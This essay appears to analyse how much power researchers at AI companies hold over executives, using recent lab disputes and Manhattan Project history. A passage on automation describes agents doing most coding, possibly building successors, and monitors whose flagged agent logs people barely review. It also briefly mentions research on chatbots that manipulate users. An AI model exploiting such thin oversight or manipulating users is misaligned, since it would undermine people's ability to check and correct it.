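Companies devote about the same share of their publications as universities do to copyright and to chatbots that manipulate their users. We would expect those shares to be unusually low if companies were mainly suppressing research that might embarrass them in court. Companies publish relatively more than universities about errors, which customers want them to fix, and much less about medicine and misinformation. This looks more like a commercial choice of topics than suppression of unfavorable findings. But the numbers are tiny, and because companies hold the conversation records needed to study manipulation, we might have expected them to publish more about it than universities do.

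The study's methods could also have distorted these counts. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to decide which papers concerned safety, and found the high-risk subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed a paper about emotional dependence that used none of those words. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and 92 abstracts were missing. They also left out system cards, the reports companies issue with new models, which contain many of the companies' own safety tests. The sample ends just before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's new rules, so it can't show their full effect. It does show some decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

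Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought that draws attention away from everyday harms by treating the model itself as a possible source of catastrophe. This school of thought can steer research without censorship, because researchers who hold this view will choose to study the model.

### Suppression, self-selection and secrecy

Very different review processes can produce the same published record. Suppose three companies have each published 20 papers about their own models, four of which report something embarrassing. At the first company, researchers wrote 40 papers, half of them embarrassing, and reviewers blocked 16 of the embarrassing papers but only four of the others. At the second, researchers wrote only 20 because they preferred other subjects, and reviewers approved them all. At the third, researchers wrote 30, and reviewers held back ten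 that explained how to defeat safeguards still in use. Only the first company suppressed bad news, but an outsider couldn't tell that from the number of papers each company published or how many were embarrassing.

Scientists also leave failures unpublished without any pressure from above, in universities as well as in AI laboratories. François Chollet, who created a test of abstract reasoning called ARC, said in 2024 that the big laboratories had tried their models on it and published nothing because the results were bad. "People only publish positive results," he added, in remarks quoted by New Savanna.

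The companies' review records could distinguish between these explanations, because they would show what researchers submitted, what reviewers rejected or delayed, and why. If reviewers applied a rule equally to flattering and embarrassing papers, the companies could more easily defend it as a way to protect secrets. An outside evaluator could read the records in confidence and report how often reviewers blocked each kind of paper.

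Even these records would omit papers that researchers decided not to write. A researcher who has watched a colleague lose six months' work to a rejection will probably choose a safer subject. Reviewers who once blocked many embarrassing papers may later approve almost everything they receive, because researchers have learned what not to submit or, like Cunningham, have left.

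## When can technical staff overrule their executives, and should they?

Executives hold the formal authority in an AI company, so technical staff can overrule an executive decision only by making it too damaging to carry out. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees did this to the company's board in November 2023. About a thousand Google employees tried to do the same to their executives in 2026 and failed.

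### Where leverage comes from

Suppose a company is about to sign a contract worth $200 million and some of its staff object. If 1,000 ordinary engineers sign a letter and 2% of them would really resign, at a cost to the company of $1 million each in delay and recruitment, their threat is worth $20 million and the company will sign the contract. If 50 leading researchers object and 20% of them would resign, at a cost of $30 million each, their threat is worth $300 million and the company should back down.

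When technical staff are scarce, each departure hurts a lab more, and outside offers make departures more likely. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

Even a hard-to-replace researcher has little reason to act alone. If resigning would cost her $6 million of unvested shares and has a 1% chance of changing the decision, she would have to value the change at $600 million to justify it. She would much rather a colleague resigned. Signing a letter puts less at risk, so executives learn little from it about who would leave. A joint threat to resign is more convincing if the people making it have somewhere else to work.

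Staff can also appeal to people outside the company. A researcher who warns that her employer's product is dangerous usually speaks against her own financial interest, so legislators, journalists and customers have some reason to believe her. Her employer then has to worry about their reaction as well as her resignation.

### The letter that restored Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men to lead a new research group.

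Three days later, OpenAI's employees sent the directors an open letter calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

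The staff's threat to leave was very strong because almost everyone had signed, and Microsoft had the money, the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the directors would have had a company with hardly any staff.

But the employees sided with a chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. They were not overruling their executives, several of whom had also signed the letter. The employees also had a financial stake in the result. They had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt.

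This doesn't prove they signed for the money. Many of them admired Altman, and the board had explained very little. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had come to believe the company would collapse without him, and that people were afraid to oppose him. Loyalty, money and fear all gave employees a reason to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which mattered most.

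The employees also made up their minds before they had seen the evidence. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to investigate, reported its findings four months later, in March 2024. It concluded, perhaps correctly, that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

### Google and the Pentagon

Google's staff overruled their executives in 2018 over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Press reports at the time said about 4,000 people had signed a letter of protest, and Google's parent company then had roughly 85,000 employees. Some employees resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. According to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power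 is Near Its Peak*, the data company Palantir took over the work. The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI on drone footage.

Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" as the limit on military use of their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's position in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures in the letter's first days, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

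That spring, when news leaked that Google was about to accept the Pentagon's terms for work on classified networks, close to 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a separate letter asking him to refuse. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, cites a DeepMind researcher's estimate that the number later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

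A thousand people were about 0.5% of the parent company's workforce, compared with nearly 5% in 2018. Google could also expect to lose far more by refusing than it had in 2018, when it lost one contract. By the spring of 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Rivals including OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, which gave Google's leaders an argument for accepting them too and left anyone who resigned in protest with fewer places to go.

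Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told the magazine that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs had weakened tech workers generally. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. In July 2026 union leaders handed Pichai a petition for job security, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Employees who are worried about keeping their jobs are poorly placed to threaten to resign.

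OpenAI's staff had partial success in a similar dispute. When the company signed its own Pentagon contract, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI changed some terms but kept the contract, and the employees' influence cannot be separated from the customers'.

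### The pacing petition and Coxon's resignation

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated AI research might soon move faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Senior leaders also signed the petition, so it was not a revolt by staff. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements of support. Only Meta's leaders were publicly divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed, but Mark Zuckerberg objected on the day the petition came out, arguing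 that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous.

Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he argued that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He was leaving the industry altogether, so nobody could accuse him of improving his position with a rival.

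Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report on messages from an internal group chat, where one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

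Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts within two days. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

His effect on Anthropic is harder to find. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei's agreement makes the episode weaker evidence of independence, because Hubinger kept his job after bluntly describing a danger that his chief executive also acknowledged. Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what a company should do about that danger, and Amodei's opinion prevailed.

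### OpenAI's politics

The clearest sign of staff influence in autumn 2026 came when Brockman backed out of part of a political donation. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September he told staff that he had no plans to give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

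Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal messages and gave the employees the credit. They probably deserve some of it. But the midterm elections were only about five weeks away, so a second gift could have achieved less than it might have in the spring, and the money was the Brockmans' own. OpenAI gave up nothing when he changed his mind. (In October the Taiwanese news site cnyes' *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reported a gift of $25 million from the couple to the same group. It is unclear whether this was the first half of the pledge or a new donation.)

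Staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Both explanations may be true, since researchers see the technology first.

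Across these disputes, staff did best when executives had little to lose by conceding or when powerful people already agreed with the staff. Neither was true of Google's Pentagon contract. But outsiders hear mainly about public disputes, and executives may quietly drop other plans because they expect their researchers to object.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in Britain have tried to turn informal leverage into legal rights. In early May 2026, Lovely reported that they had voted to unionise, the first workers at a frontier AI company to do so. Apparently only union members voted. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that no vote to unionise had yet taken place.

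They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They weren't asking for more pay. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates but avoid work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model.

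On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports about 1,000 eligible staff. A union official accused management of treating the talks as box-ticking, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff who opposed a union.

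The ballot had not taken place as of 1 December. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the organisers need more yes votes than no votes and hope that over half of the London office will take part. A third union, Prospect, has separately gained access to Google's British offices to recruit, under a new law described in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

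Winning the ballot might not give the staff what they want. DeepMind argues that a recognised union could not bargain over which contracts the company accepts. British law supports this, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The union would still be in a stronger position to ask, and it could organise a lawful strike.

Sofia Liguori, a former researcher, has already influenced DeepMind without a ballot. She resigned over its military work and published its employment agreement, which included a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, even in existing contracts.

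### The case for executive authority

Staff can win a dispute without deserving to. The case for leaving the final decision to executives has four premises:

1. A company needs one plan, and a company that slows down alone may only hand its lead to a rival.
2. Some decisions depend on secrets that most employees can't know.
3. The law holds directors and executives responsible for the company's decisions.
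4. Nobody elected the researchers.

If these are true, the argument goes, executives should decide even when their researchers know more about the technology.

Staff who want to force a delay face a serious coordination problem. If three companies are equally advanced and the staff at one of them force a six-month delay, the other two still finish their models on schedule, and the most cautious workforce then has the least influence over what happens next. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI's leading figures that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

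This is a good reason for someone to coordinate the companies, but executives aren't obviously the best people to do it. They compete with one another, and competition law limits what they can agree to. Researchers, however, have friends at rival companies. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told the New York Times that colleagues had been organising through encrypted chats and private dinners, and the pacing petition was signed by people at more companies than any one chief executive could give orders to. Neither executives nor researchers can bind a laboratory in another country, which is why the petition's signatories addressed a government.

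The argument from security depends on what the secret is. An executive may know about a spy or a military threat that she can't describe to 5,000 people, and staff who overrule her may be wrong for reasons they will never learn. But executives can also cite security to hide things that are merely embarrassing. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said many colleagues hadn't known about the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them. OpenAI published part of its own Pentagon contract, so at least some of the terms didn't have to be secret. When secrecy is necessary, a few trusted employees could examine the evidence on behalf of the rest.

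Legal accountability favours executives more clearly. Shareholders can sue directors, regulators can penalise the company, and a board can dismiss its chief executive, but nobody can dismiss 700 employees for a bad collective decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff in effect removed the board members the chief executive answered to. That case shows that employees can use the leverage that might restrain a leader to protect one from restraint instead.

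Accountability also has limits. Directors answer mainly for harm to the company, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and no court could undo a catastrophe of the kind Hubinger described.

Nobody elected the researchers, who are few, highly paid and unlike the public in many ways, and nobody elected the executives. Coxon's objection to private companies making such decisions applies to both groups, and suggests that legislators should decide. Until they do, it helps to distinguish refusing to do certain work from dictating what the company does. A researcher who won't work on a targeting system needs no mandate from voters, just as a doctor needs none to refuse to take part in executions. But a group that dictates which bills its company supports is exercising political power, and the public can reasonably ask what gives it the right to do so.

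The distinction between refusing and vetoing fails when the people refusing are irreplaceable. If only 12 people can train a company's next model and all of them refuse, they have vetoed it. Google's staff were far from having that power in 2018, when the Pentagon could find another supplier. Leading AI researchers might be closer to having it, at least for now.

### What automation does to leverage

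Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to destroy their own bargaining power. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company can replace its scarcest employees by buying more chips. In the earlier example, 50 leading researchers could block a $200 million contract because each departure would cost $30 million. If AI agents could take over enough of their work to cut that cost to $10 million, the threat would be worth only $100 million and the company would sign the contract.

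*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures on how much technical work AI agents do. Agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. They led under 1% of its research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a general request. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday in November. The companies expect agents to be able to develop their successors without people in 2027 or 2028. The paper is about the danger of losing control of AI and doesn't discuss the bargaining power of technical staff, so applying its figures to that question requires some inference.

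The figures could also mean that some researchers gain leverage. Suppose agents can do 90% of a project's work 20 times as fast as people can. The project will finish about seven times sooner, and the tenth that people still do will take up 69% of the time. If those people walked out, the project would stop, and the company would lose about seven times as much progress per day as before the speedup. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Some people's leverage may therefore increase until agents can do the last of the work, and then fall very quickly.

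Pistillo and colleagues found that humans still set the general direction of research and approve the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as releasing a model. The people with that power will mostly be senior: chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees. A junior researcher whose value lay in writing good code may already have lost much of that value.

Researchers could also lose the knowledge that makes them worth listening to. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. A researcher who wants to warn the board or the public will increasingly have to rely on one agent's summary of what other agents did. If executives can read the same summary, she loses the real authority that came from knowing more than they did. Executives may not gain that authority, however, because they could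 end up approving agents' proposals without understanding them either.

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before the company can say that agents could replace them. A formal agreement could outlast the shortage of researchers that made it possible. But it would protect only the people who still had jobs, so a right to refuse military work would do little to restrain Google if agents could do the work instead.

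## How much independence did scientists have in wartime projects?

In early 1943 the United States government needed nuclear physicists to design an atomic bomb, and many of the best were already working on radar. Those who agreed to join the project won a great deal of freedom over how to build the bomb but had almost no say over what the government did with it.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a Berkeley theorist who had never managed anything large and had no Nobel Prize, to direct its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The physicist Isidor Rabi considered him "absolutely the most unlikely choice". *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) cites a biographer of Groves who suspected that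 Oppenheimer got the job because he was willing to put the laboratory under military control.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, supervised the science for the government. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of 25 February 1943 set out who would decide what. Groves had "over-all executive responsibility" for the project, under a Military Policy Committee. Oppenheimer would conduct the scientific work to reach "the desired goals as outlined by the Military Policy Committee" as early as possible. He would also be responsible for secrecy among his civilian staff and their families. A commanding officer who reported directly to Groves would look after the soldiers, housing and guards, but Oppenheimer would decide which secrecy precautions were necessary.

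The scientists could therefore decide how to do their work, but the committee set their goal. Groves also supervised them closely through telephone calls, teletype messages and frequent visits. The University of California formally employed them and ran the laboratory under a contract with the War Department, but Thorpe and Shapin found that it did little beyond business management and purchasing. The contract mattered mainly because it made the scientists civilians, who could argue with a general and could resign.

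### Refusing to become officers

Groves originally wanted the scientists to be army officers. Oppenheimer agreed and took the army's medical examination. On 30 January 1943 he met Rabi and three other physicists, Robert Bacher, Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez, at a New York hotel to discuss why so few people would join him. Seidel, in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, quotes Bacher's recollection that it took some time to get Oppenheimer to admit who would have final authority, and that the answer "horrified" them.

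They thought a scientist would find it hard to criticise the work of someone who outranked him. They also feared that if the army gave an order on any question, the laboratory would have to obey and would "in effect lose its scientific autonomy", as Oppenheimer reported to Conant. He warned that because physicists stuck together, men who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

Groves and Conant offered a compromise in their February letter. The laboratory would be civilian at first, and the scientists would become officers when large-scale work with dangerous materials began, no earlier than 1 January 1944. Nobody would have to accept a commission. Bacher took the job in a letter that was also his resignation, effective on the day the laboratory became military. He explained to Sherwin (1983), in *Robert Bacher’s Interview*, "I knew you could not run it that way."

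Most scientists who threaten to leave wait for their employer to break a promise, then have to decide in the middle of the work, when leaving would mean abandoning colleagues and a result they want to see. Bacher avoided this problem by resigning in advance. By 1944 he was running the experimental physics division and would have been hard to replace. According to Bacher, Groves never mentioned the subject again.

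The physicists' resistance worked partly because they could do other war work instead. Rabi stayed at the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and came to Los Alamos only as a consultant. Felix Bloch joined Los Alamos but left to work on radar. Seidel found that even with the compromise, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came.

It isn't clear that Rabi and Bacher were right to predict that a military laboratory would fail. William Parsons, a navy captain, headed the division that was the largest by 1944. By May 1945 about half of the laboratory's 2,200 workers were enlisted soldiers with technical training. But those soldiers took their orders at work from civilian scientists. When Groves wanted to put junior officers in charge of them at the explosives sites, the chemist George Kistiakowsky objected that the officers would be no better trained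 than some of the men, and he apparently got his way.

### Free discussion behind a fence

Groves kept secrets mainly through compartmentalization, telling each person only what he needed for his own job. He called it "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people work harder by forcing them to "stick to their knitting". Many scientists thought it slowed them down, because a physicist who doesn't know what problem a chemist is stuck on can't offer a solution. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over the policy in April 1943, within weeks of arriving.

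The next month the physicist Hans Bethe proposed a regular colloquium at which the staff would hear about work in every part of the laboratory. Oppenheimer described the whole programme at the first one, and Groves complained. Oppenheimer argued that the colloquium was good for effectiveness, morale and security, and they compromised by admitting only staff with scientific degrees, which shut out most of the soldiers and the civilian technicians. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* adds that Groves banned any discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details at the project's other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

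In return for being allowed to talk freely to one another, the scientists at Los Alamos accepted tight control of their contact with everyone else. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in an emergency. Censors read their letters, and security staff listened to some of their long-distance calls. Elsewhere in the project, compartmentalization remained in force, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves had reason to worry about leaks, because two of the Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were passing details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

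The scientists had substantial technical freedom. In the summer of 1944 they realised that plutonium gave off too many neutrons for the design they had intended to use, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. The plutonium would start to react before the pieces came together, and the bomb would fizzle. They turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Implosion had been a marginal effort until then, but within a year it occupied almost 35% of the laboratory's staff.

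Control tightened as the bomb neared completion. Parsons asked for a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" with authority to override opposition to schedules and design decisions. In March 1945 Oppenheimer set up the Cowpuncher Committee to "ride herd" on the implosion work. This history fits quite well with Aghion and colleagues' model, in which scientists should have freedom early in a line of research and direction late, although here the whole process took only about two years.

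Scientists' memories of Los Alamos may exaggerate their freedom. Several recalled their time there as the best of their lives and credited Oppenheimer personally with the open discussion. Thorpe and Shapin point out that he left his deputies to enforce deadlines, so his colleagues associated him with the colloquium rather than the Cowpuncher Committee. Most of the praise came from senior physicists. Rabi, who shared their enthusiasm, later admitted that not everybody had felt it.

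Groves also overruled scientists on technical questions, sometimes with good reason. Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Enrico Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor, objected when Groves hired the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant. According to Groves's memoirs, as quoted by the blogger Winter, they claimed they could design and build it themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. Construction eventually needed 45,000 workers. Groves's account favours himself, but the scientists do seem to have misjudged a kind of work they had never done.

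### Who would hear the Chicago scientists?

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished its main tasks, and some of its scientists began to think about what the bomb would do to the world. Germany surrendered in May, just after Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. The four members of its scientific panel were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, and Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Chicago work. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

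Back in Chicago, Compton told his staff that the panel would consider their suggestions. Seven of them, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck, finished a report ten days after the committee made its recommendation. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they wrote, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb, because other countries could repeat the work within a few years. They proposed exploding a bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They added that anyone who thought an agreement impossible should want to delay using the bomb even longer, to increase America's lead.

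The Franck Report didn't claim any authority on national policy. It said the scientists felt obliged to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. Technical staff at AI companies now make much the same argument.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Compton left it with a covering letter pointing out that Franck's committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's office then asked the scientific panel for its opinion. According to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016), on 16 June the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, the panel's four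 scientists wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The panel answered a different question from Franck's. Von Hippel and Yoshida observe that he had wanted a demonstration to the allies, to make arms control possible after the war, while the panel considered whether a demonstration to Japan would end the war. The panel's question was at least partly technical. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that a fireball over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no damage to convince the others. A bomb dropped on a forest near the city would have left a scorched area three kilometres across. They think that might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of distant Hiroshima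 did, but nobody can know.

The panel disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. But its phrase "no acceptable alternative", like Ines's verdict on her company's log, combines a technical finding with a judgement about what is acceptable. The panel's members were four of the most respected physicists in the country, and three of them directed major parts of the project. Their conclusion gave the government scientific support for a decision its committee had already recommended. The committee confirmed that recommendation on 21 June.

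### A petition and a poll

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Chicago who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to start the American programme, tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, directly. His first draft, dated 3 July and reproduced as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it. To win more support, Szilard rewrote it to allow the bombs to be used if the United States published its surrender terms in detail and Japan refused them. He and 69 colleagues signed this version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test.

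Szilard had also sent the earlier draft of his petition to friends at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded them that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, although protest was far more dangerous in Germany. He asked Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Teller declined. Teller later wrote that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists shouldn't use their prestige to influence political decisions. Oppenheimer had fought for his staff's right to discuss how to build the bomb, but by Teller's account he discouraged them from campaigning about its use.

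Meanwhile Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. (He gave the date as Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. Historians usually put the poll on Thursday the 12th.)

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
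|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
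| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

An official who wanted to drop the bomb could add the first two rows and report that 61% of the scientists favoured using it on Japan, while Szilard could add the middle three and report that 83% wanted some kind of demonstration. The most popular option, a "military demonstration", was also the vaguest, since it could mean flattening a forest or destroying a small city. The scientists voted in secret, but they had no control over the wording of the poll or how their superiors interpreted the result.

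Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves disliked Szilard and thought such meddling would endanger the project, and he didn't send the petition to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The order to drop the bombs had gone out on 25 July, and the first destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

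Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which let a man who wanted it to fail decide when it arrived. Reading it probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind, since he already had advice from his committee and the panel. But he would have learned that scientists who had helped make the bomb disagreed with the four who advised him.

Officials were also hostile to the scientists themselves. In 1942 Groves had tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused. After the war, officials drew up lists that marked each signer of the petition as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date the signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists don't show who lost a job because of the petition, and thousands of people were leaving the project anyway. Wellerstein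 (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that when Franck's colleagues wanted to publish their report in 1946, censors removed political sentences as well as technical ones. In an archive copy he deciphered a crossed-out warning that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany", although he was unsure of the word "nascent".

### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944, left that December. He had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. By his account, he resigned when James Chadwick, the head of the mission, told him of an intelligence report that the Germans weren't building one. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

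Rotblat may not have left the Manhattan Project entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, describes an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and it suited Chadwick to remove people who weren't British from the mission. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland. He warned readers that he had left personal matters out of his story. He may have wanted to leave for moral reasons, and Chadwick may also have been glad to see him go.

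Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard only that he was worried about his wife, and he didn't publish his account until 1985, so his departure couldn't encourage anyone else to leave. Most of the others seem to have been too absorbed in the work to consider leaving. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that once the work had begun he stopped thinking about why he had joined.

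### Lindemann's arithmetic

On 4 July 1945, while Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves wrote to the British physicist Frederick Lindemann, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. Groves was looking for something to use against Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Lindemann was an obvious person to ask because he was an old friend of Winston Churchill's and had been his scientific adviser throughout the war, with constant access to him and a statistical office of his own.

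Lindemann was a long-standing rival of Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the committee that brought radar into Britain's air defences. Lindemann joined that committee in 1935 and quarrelled with the other members. In 1936 two of them, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, resigned in protest, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. His colleagues could force him out because the ministry needed them more than it needed him. After Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann's position depended only on Churchill's confidence.

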